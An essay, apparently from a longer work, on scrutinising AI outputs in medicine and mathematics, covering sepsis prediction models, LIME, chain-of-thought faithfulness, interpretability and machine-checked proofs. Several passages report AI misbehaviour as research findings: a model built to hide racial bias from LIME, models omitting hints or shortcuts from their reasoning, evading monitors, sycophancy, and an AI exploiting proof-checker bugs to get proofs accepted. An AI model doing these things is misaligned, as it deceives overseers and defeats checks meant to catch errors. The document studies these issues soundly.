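Hospitals have learned most of these lessons again from software that predicts sepsis. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It used a form of regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient much as a risk score does, so its failures cannot be blamed on the kind of opacity that makes deep neural networks hard to follow. However, the model was proprietary, and many hospitals use such tools without testing them first.

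An independent test of Epic's sepsis model, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 for separating patients with sepsis from the rest, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, it detected only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later combined three studies and found a score of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

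One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor usually orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so a prediction could be counted as correct when it only repeated her suspicion. Counting correct predictions would not reveal this unless someone also checked what the doctor knew at the time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, after each system had adjusted it to its own patients. It outperformed the first version in all four, with performance scores from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had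 used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Even at the locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The definitions yielded 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the model's second version scored 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. Each definition serves a different purpose, such as public health surveillance or reporting on hospital quality. Doctors have to decide which cases an alert should catch before anyone can say how well it works.

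Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. They checked its performance every week for nearly six months and found no decline. Silent testing shows how well a model predicts but not whether its alerts help patients. Once clinicians see the alerts, hospitals can find out whether patients do better, but it becomes harder to measure how accurate the predictions are.

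A model's alerts can make it look more accurate than it is, because the definition used by Wong and colleagues counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs are failing. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and give antibiotics to 15 others whose organs are failing for a different reason. The records will then show 35 cases of sepsis, and 35% of the alerts will seem correct. Wong and colleagues recognised this danger and checked whether recorded sepsis had become more common after the new version arrived. It had not, which makes a large distortion less likely.

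Monitoring is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. In August 2025, four years after the first independent test, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

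## Can explanations of an AI system make its outputs open to deliberation?

Trials and monitoring can show how often a system is right, but Mary wanted to know why the hormonal treatment ranked so low for her. Developers have tried to answer such questions by building models simple enough to read, having a second program explain an opaque model's output, and having language models write out their reasoning. All of these give a doctor and patient something to discuss, but the discussion scrutinises the output only if a good objection to the explanation is also a good objection to the output. This is true of a readable model, but for the other kinds of explanation it depends on how closely the explanation matches what produced the output, which researchers have to test.

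### Models that people can read

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the prediction. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree. A formula with two inputs is clearly interpretable and a network with millions of weights clearly is not, but nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies.

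The best-known argument for using interpretable models relies on an example from criminal justice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, with three rules that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person.

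The algorithm finds such rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules with 34% errors scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, while a list of eight rules with 31% errors scores 0.31 + 0.08 = 0.39, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and others can dispute that choice.

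The data used by a short model are also easier to check for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A defendant can easily check a form that lists only his age and number of offences.

However, COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it, so it is opaque because it is secret, not complex. The comparison shows that 130 facts were no more useful than three, but it does not show that three rules can match a deep network.

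The pneumonia research in which asthma seemed to protect patients provides a better test. In the 1990s the most accurate model was a neural network, which scored 0.86 for separating patients who died from those who survived, against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because they had also trained a readable list of rules. They decided against using the network, which might have learned the same rule and others like it that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues built a readable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as the best opaque alternative. It adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so a doctor could look at the curve for asthma and correct it.

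Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, because people who can understand a model can also improve it. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

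Images are a harder case because a single pixel of a mammogram means nothing. Rudin suggests that networks could classify images by comparing them with known examples. A radiologist might then see that a network had matched the edges of two tumours, and object that the edges are not alike. But the network would still calculate the similarity in layers that she could not follow, so she might not learn why it had matched them.

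Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), accept that interpretable models may be less accurate for images and genetic sequences. They would put accuracy first in a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms. But they would use an interpretable model to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance. Rudin proposes that the law should forbid opaque models in some high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task, so that hospitals would at least know how much accuracy they gain by using an opaque one.

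### When a less accurate model might serve patients better

London called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal too, because a system helps patients only through what doctors do with its advice. People often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, and more readily if they find the program opaque. Accuracy also sometimes matters less than London assumes. One pathologist told researchers that a system that only pointed out suspicious areas didn't need to be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those areas anyway.

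A rough calculation shows how a doctor could make better decisions with the less accurate of two systems. Suppose she picks the better of two treatments in 80% of cases, an opaque system does so in 92% and a readable one in 88%, and their errors are independent. If she follows the opaque system in half of their disagreements because she cannot tell which of them is right, she will be right in 86% of cases. If the readable system's reasons lead her to accept four out of five of its good corrections and reject three out of five of its bad ones, she will be right in about 90%.

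If she always followed the opaque system, however, she would be right 92% of the time, so a hospital might do better to persuade its doctors to defer to it. The argument also assumes that reasons help people recognise bad advice, which may be false. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that readable models will sometimes be better for patients. Establishing when they are better would require trials that compare doctors using each kind of model.

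### How LIME explains a single prediction

If a hospital keeps its opaque model, it can add a post-hoc explanation. One of the most widely used methods is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME never looks inside the model. It works as follows:

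1. It lists facts from the patient's record, here that she is sneezing, has a headache and is not tired.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the record, leaving out some of the facts at random.
3. It runs the opaque model on each copy and records the predicted probability of flu.
4. It gives a copy more weight the more closely it resembles the original record.
5. It fits a simple formula to these predictions, in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

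LIME finds the formula *g* that minimizes the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where *f*(*z*) is the opaque model's output for copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the formula's output, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. LIME also limits how many facts the formula can use, so that people can read it.

The table gives invented outputs for five records. The formula starts at 40 points, adds 30 for sneezing and 20 for headache, and subtracts 10 if tiredness is absent. For simplicity, it is fitted only to the first four rows.

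| Facts in the record | Opaque model | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sneezing, headache, not tired | 80% | 80% |
| Headache, not tired | 50% | 50% |
| Sneezing, not tired | 60% | 60% |
| Sneezing, headache | 90% | 90% |
| Not tired | 5% | 30% |

The doctor can now challenge the explanation. If she knows that the patient has hay fever, she can discount the sneezing and lower the estimate from 80% to 50%. The opaque model would also give 50% if the sneezing were left out of the record, so her objection to the explanation is also an objection to the output. But if she discounts the headache as well, the formula gives 30% and the model gives 5%, because the formula is reliable only for records very similar to the original.

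Explanations of this kind can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered to the prediction, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

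In another test, a program classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy, but its accuracy on ordinary websites was only 57%. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. People with no training in machine learning then marked words that seemed irrelevant, and retraining the program without those words made it much more accurate on the websites. Their objections changed the system, which Mary's doctor could not do by asking about the network's error rate.

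But LIME's results also depend on choices the doctor does not see, such as how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the patient. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies is a source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. The copies may also describe patients who could not exist. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020. They built a model that used race to judge real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected LIME's artificial copies, so LIME's explanations could leave race out.

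### Does the explaining method need explaining?

Durán and Jongsma object more generally that explanation only moves the problem of opacity from the model to whatever explains it. Suppose a second program is meant to show a doctor how an opaque model classifies skin cancers. The picture it produces may be convincing even if the program has left out something important or found groups that do not exist, so she has no reason to believe the picture unless she understands the second program too. A third program that explained the second would raise the same problem.

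This regress argument assumes that people can trust an explaining method only if they can follow its workings. But people can also test a method on cases where they already know the answer, as they might check a thermometer in melting ice. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way. They trained simple models to judge book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words had mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. Durán and Jongsma have particular reason to accept such evidence because, under computational reliabilism, people can trust an opaque process that has been shown to be reliable.

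The test does not show that LIME works equally well on deep networks, where nobody knows the right answer. The evidence for some other methods is poor. Hatherley and colleagues report that heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network, can look reassuring even when the network is untrained. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps of one photograph, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not how it used them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) cites a proof that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

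Explanation may therefore still be possible, but the regress argument shows that a hospital needs evidence for the explaining method as well as for the model, preferably from models like the one it uses.

### Actual reasons and good reasons

Babic and Cohen object that even a plausible post-hoc explanation does not give the real reason for a decision. They imagine a prisoner who asks a court clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk notices that, in the morning's decisions, everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he had not. The clerk does not know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

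The comparison applies to programs that only look for patterns in past decisions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have used race, because age and criminal record correlate with race and could have produced the same pattern.

It fits LIME less well, because LIME changes the input and runs the model again, as if the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case with a diploma added. If changing the T-shirt made no difference to the decision, LIME would give it little or no weight. LIME can therefore provide evidence of what a prediction depends on, but not of what causes the disease. For example, sneezing may raise the predicted probability of flu, but a medicine that stopped the sneezing would not cure the patient.

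Another of Babic and Cohen's criticisms does apply to LIME. They imagine a law school that uses a network to choose students by their grades and test scores. The boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and the explaining program approximates it with a straight line. A line that explains why one applicant was rejected may imply that another should have been admitted, although the network rejected her too, so the program needs a different line for her. If the two applicants compared their explanations, they would find that the school had not applied either one as a general rule. A doctor faces the same difficulty when she tries to apply the explanation of one patient's result to the next patient.

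The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks that the actual reasons for a decision matter less than Babic and Cohen suppose. As they describe her view, a bank that refuses a loan needs to give a legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low credit score, whether or not its algorithm relied on that reason. Babic and Cohen answer that people who ask for reasons normally expect to hear what led to the decision.

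In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects an improvement to his organisation's equipment, saying there is no money for it, when he is really worried about his own position. The lack of money is a good justification, but he would still refuse if the money appeared. Similarly, an applicant who raised her credit score might be refused again. People can discuss such reasons without being able to change the decision, so the discussion is not deliberative scrutiny of it.

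Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless think that post-hoc explanations can help a doctor justify her own decisions. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the inputs changed. A doctor who can do this knows something useful about the model, even if she can't describe its calculations. The manager's colleagues lacked this ability, since his explanation would have led them to predict the wrong response to new money. Helping people make correct predictions is therefore a better test of an explanation than copying the model's workings exactly.

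Oh argues that scientists can use imperfect explanations as hypotheses and test them against the world. The mathematicians who studied knots did this by examining which inputs their network relied on, then proving a theorem without the network. But doctors can rarely run such tests while a patient is waiting.

### Experiments with clinicians

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI model. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps.

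The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only the predictions and by 9.1 when they also saw heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians could have noticed the bias from the heat maps, which highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the disease. But about two-thirds of them had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

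In a 2024 study, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the image, and some with a global one, which showed similar past cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. If nine-tenths of the advice were correct, overall accuracy would be about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones. The difference would come from physicians accepting correct advice more often, since local explanations didn't help them catch more of the wrong advice than global ones did.

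Julian Senoner and colleagues got a more encouraging result in the same year. In their study, as Hatherley and colleagues report, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with a system's predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations help them scrutinise its advice. In a study of melanoma diagnosis by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, also from 2024, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system but did not make them significantly more accurate than the AI's predictions alone did.

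One possible reason for the mixed results is that explanations help only when they make advice easier to check. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced people's overreliance on an AI's help with mazes when checking the answer without them would have taken much more effort. A mark around a small lesion can show a radiologist where to look, and she can then see the lesion for herself. If the mark covers a whole lung, she has nearly as much work to do as she would without it, though she may still feel reassured.

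### When a language model writes out its reasoning

A language model's written reasoning looks much more like the conversation Mary wanted. The model can mention her receptors, compare treatments and answer her questions. Reasoning written before an answer can also influence that answer, because the model produces text piece by piece and each piece depends on what it has already written. LIME's formula cannot influence the output it explains, because it is produced afterward.

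Experiments can test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answers changed. The answers changed often on some sets of questions but rarely on others, which suggests that the reasoning contributed little to the answers in those sets.

Researchers can also test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so readers could not take a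 long explanation to be a complete one.

These models are old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Written reasoning may reveal more when the model needs it to get the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task was too hard to complete without intermediate steps. A doctor could therefore learn more from a model's written steps in a long dose calculation than from the reasons it gives for a diagnosis it could have made at once.

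Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to pass a task without doing it properly. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training a medical model to give reasons that doctors approve of could make its reasons more acceptable without improving its decisions.

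A doctor can test for herself whether a model's stated reason was decisive. If the model advises against a drug because of the patient's poor kidney function, she can change the kidney result and ask again in a new conversation. If the advice stays the same, and no other factor would lead the model to advise against the drug, the stated reason was probably not decisive. It may still be a good reason, and she can check it against the medical evidence.

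If she argues with the model instead, a changed answer may not mean that her scrutiny succeeded. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when users merely questioned them. Discussing a decision with an adviser who gives way to bad objections as readily as to good ones can change the decision, but it does not make the decision more likely to be right.

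### Reading the network directly

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with what happened inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is correct but is not the method it had used.

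Such work would be easier if each neuron, or unit in a layer, represented a single recognisable concept, but on the standard view most do not. A network may need to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. In one well-known image network, for example, a single neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers have therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, but they then need evidence that it represents the first one accurately, just as they do for LIME.

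Recent findings suggest that neurons may be easier to understand than this view implies. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are considered separately. A neuron might respond positively to drug doses and negatively to dates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have several jobs, as long as it usually does only one at a time.

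If these findings hold for medical networks, they would remove one obstacle to scrutiny. A researcher could look for a neuron that responds to the letters on an X-ray, switch it off and see whether the diagnosis changes. But a network's size would still be a problem. If 90% of the neurons in a network of a million each had one main function, 100,000 would not, and nobody could keep the other 900,000 in mind. Researchers would have to find the few that mattered for a given patient and show how they worked together. Even then, a doctor would have to judge whether the concepts those neurons represented were good grounds for the diagnosis.

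### Features for which people have no concept

She could make that judgement only if she recognised the concepts. Boge (2024) worries in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that sometimes nobody will. He argues that networks succeed because they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions concepts serve in human reasoning. He doesn't call them concepts, partly because networks still make mistakes that someone with the real concept would not.

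The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioner. Computer scientists use his name for networks that rely on shortcuts, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. Boge is concerned with the opposite case, in which a network finds a feature that predicts the answer in new data as well as old, but people cannot identify the feature or have no concept for it. More testing would not expose a mistake, because there would be none. Even a perfect account of the network's neurons might only lead researchers to a feature they could not describe.

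Photographs of the retina provide a possible example. Ophthalmologists generally cannot tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, but in 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could do so very accurately. Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues later investigated how this was possible, using a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and then averages the results. It did as well as a more complex network, and its design let the researchers see which patches mattered. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, at the centre of vision.

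They could not say exactly what differed in those places. People may yet learn to see the difference, as radiologists learn to see signs that patients cannot, and doctors could then name it and argue about it. Until then, an ophthalmologist who doubts the network's answer can point to the optic disc but cannot say what about it would show that the network was wrong.

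## When a result can be checked by machine, does anyone need to understand it?

An ophthalmologist who cannot name the feature behind a network's answer can check only the answer. A mathematician who doubts an AI system's proof can use a much simpler program to check every step. In 2026 mathematicians accepted one such proof before anyone understood it. People can therefore know that a theorem is true without following its proof, but they still need to understand enough to confirm that it is the theorem they meant to prove and to work out what it means. This approach is of only limited use in medicine, because doctors can rarely prove a claim before they have to act on it.

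### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that if this map contained any of those arrangements, four colours would be enough for it after all. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, so nobody could repeat them by hand.

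The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read through and check it. They believed this theorem partly because they trusted a machine, much as a physicist trusts an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community that accepts results from Simon, a brilliant Martian, and eventually writes "Simon says" in place of arguments it can't follow. He granted that people had better evidence for trusting a computer than for trusting Simon, but thought both were appeals to authority.

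Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. A valid argument stays valid even if it is too long to read. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was right that mathematicians had a new kind of reason to believe the theorem.

Human review doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct either. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem about how addition and multiplication relate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), the proof ran to more than 500 pages and nearly all mathematicians could not make sense of it. Two mathematicians who translated large parts of it into familiar terms found what one called an unfixable gap, and Mochizuki answered that they had failed to understand him. If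 someone rewrote his argument so that a computer could check each step, and it passed, his critics would have to concede, but if nobody managed this, he could still blame the people who tried.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq to complete a proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians then had to trust only a general-purpose checker, not Appel and Haken's programs. The proof assistant used for the results of 2026 is Lean, which has a large community library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

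A small example shows what such a program does. Two rules define addition for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. *a* + 0 = *a*
2. *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

Rule 1 only covers adding zero on the right, so the statement that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n* needs a proof. When *n* is 0, rule 1 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Assume that 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k*. Rule 2 turns 0 + (*k* + 1) into (0 + *k*) + 1, which equals *k* + 1 by the assumption. The statement is therefore true of 0, and whenever it is true of one number it is true of the next, so it is true of every number.

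If an AI system had cited rule 1 for the step from 0 + (*k* + 1) to *k* + 1, Lean would have rejected the proof, even though the two sides are equal, because rule 1 applies only when the number on the right is 0.

The kernel, a small part of Lean, does this checking. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and its mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel checks the finished proof. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the kernel also works very differently from an AI model, since it applies fixed logical rules and uses no statistics.

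From evidence of reliability, Mary's doctor might know that a network is right about 95% of women and still not know whether it is right about her. The kernel, by contrast, checks the particular proof it is given, so nobody has to decide which class of cases the proof belongs to or how often the AI system errs. People do have to trust the kernel, but specialists can read its code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

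Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing, partly with Richard Taylor. Deliberative scrutiny worked well here, but it took several experts months.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote a formal version of the theorem's proof in 11 days in August 2026. The formal proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which part to finish soon. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so people had understood the proof for three decades before a machine checked it. Kevin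 Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Scientific American puts the full proof at up to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat it as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with more than 1,000 further pages.

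In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Some errors were to be expected, since even one slip per 100 pages would mean 150 in 15,000 pages. Human scrutiny had missed these details but was right about the theorem. Specialists who know why a result holds can often tell that a slip is repairable, whereas a kernel rejects a proof for any mistake, trivial or fatal.

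### When the checker is wrong

Proof assistants have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a tiny piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The company's researchers combined the two results into a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, was not at fault. The "proof" worked only because it treated the output of compiled code as an extra axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof uses, and here it listed a fourth besides the standard three.

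A more serious bug, in July 2026, was in the kernel itself. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within about an hour of the report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

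An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it also accepted the disproof because Kumar had exploited a separate bug in nanoda at the same time (Lean, 2026). If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in 1,000, both would accept only one in a million if their errors were independent, but the errors are not independent when someone looks for a bug in each checker and builds a single file to exploit both. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted could end up doing the same.

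Anyone who read Kumar's file could see the cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* nevertheless bets that within a year a false proof will get past human and AI reviewers as well as the software. This would be easier if the proof were very long.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The longest proof so far concerns the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and that a formula going back to Gauss estimates about 78,627. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the zeta function. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½. If the hypothesis is true, the errors in the estimate stay small.

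On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those steps and that his summary of them might make no sense.

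Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof within a day. Drawing on their joint statement, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describe what they did:

1. They compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions.
2. They compared the statement it proved with the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it.
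3. They exported the proof as inert data, so that no code hidden in the files could interfere with the checking.
4. They ran several checkers on the export, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

These steps address the weaknesses that the false proofs had exploited. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* observes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once.

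In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, describes an unprecedented situation. He says mathematicians know the proof is correct, but "we just don't know what the proof is". By Humphreys's definition, the proof is opaque to everyone, including its author. If accepted practice required somebody to follow the grounds for a claim, mathematicians could not have accepted this one.

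A defender of the requirement could answer that people did scrutinise the proof. They asked what it assumed, whether it proved the right statement and whether the checkers could accept a faulty proof, and a bad answer to any of these would have changed the verdict. A reader can also pick any of the 17 million lines and find out exactly what justifies it, which nobody can do with a weight in Mary's network. Nobody can yet take in the proof as a whole, but it is open to scrutiny at every point, and that seems to be enough for believing the theorem.

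The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a delay of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI, and that the institute has not yet decided what to do.

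### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement expresses what they meant. Mistakes here are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a formula that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1 would be easy to prove, since the zeta function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept the proof.

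Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the statement to suit their proof, because other people had written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal version in Mathlib, where any number theorist could examine it. New theorems lack this protection, particularly if an AI system also invents the definitions they depend on. Deliberative scrutiny is then needed from someone who knows the subject, who must read those definitions and ask whether they capture the intended ideas, although they are far shorter than the proof.

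The kernel also does not assess whether a theorem is important. It would accept a proof that 123,456 + 1 = 123,457 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

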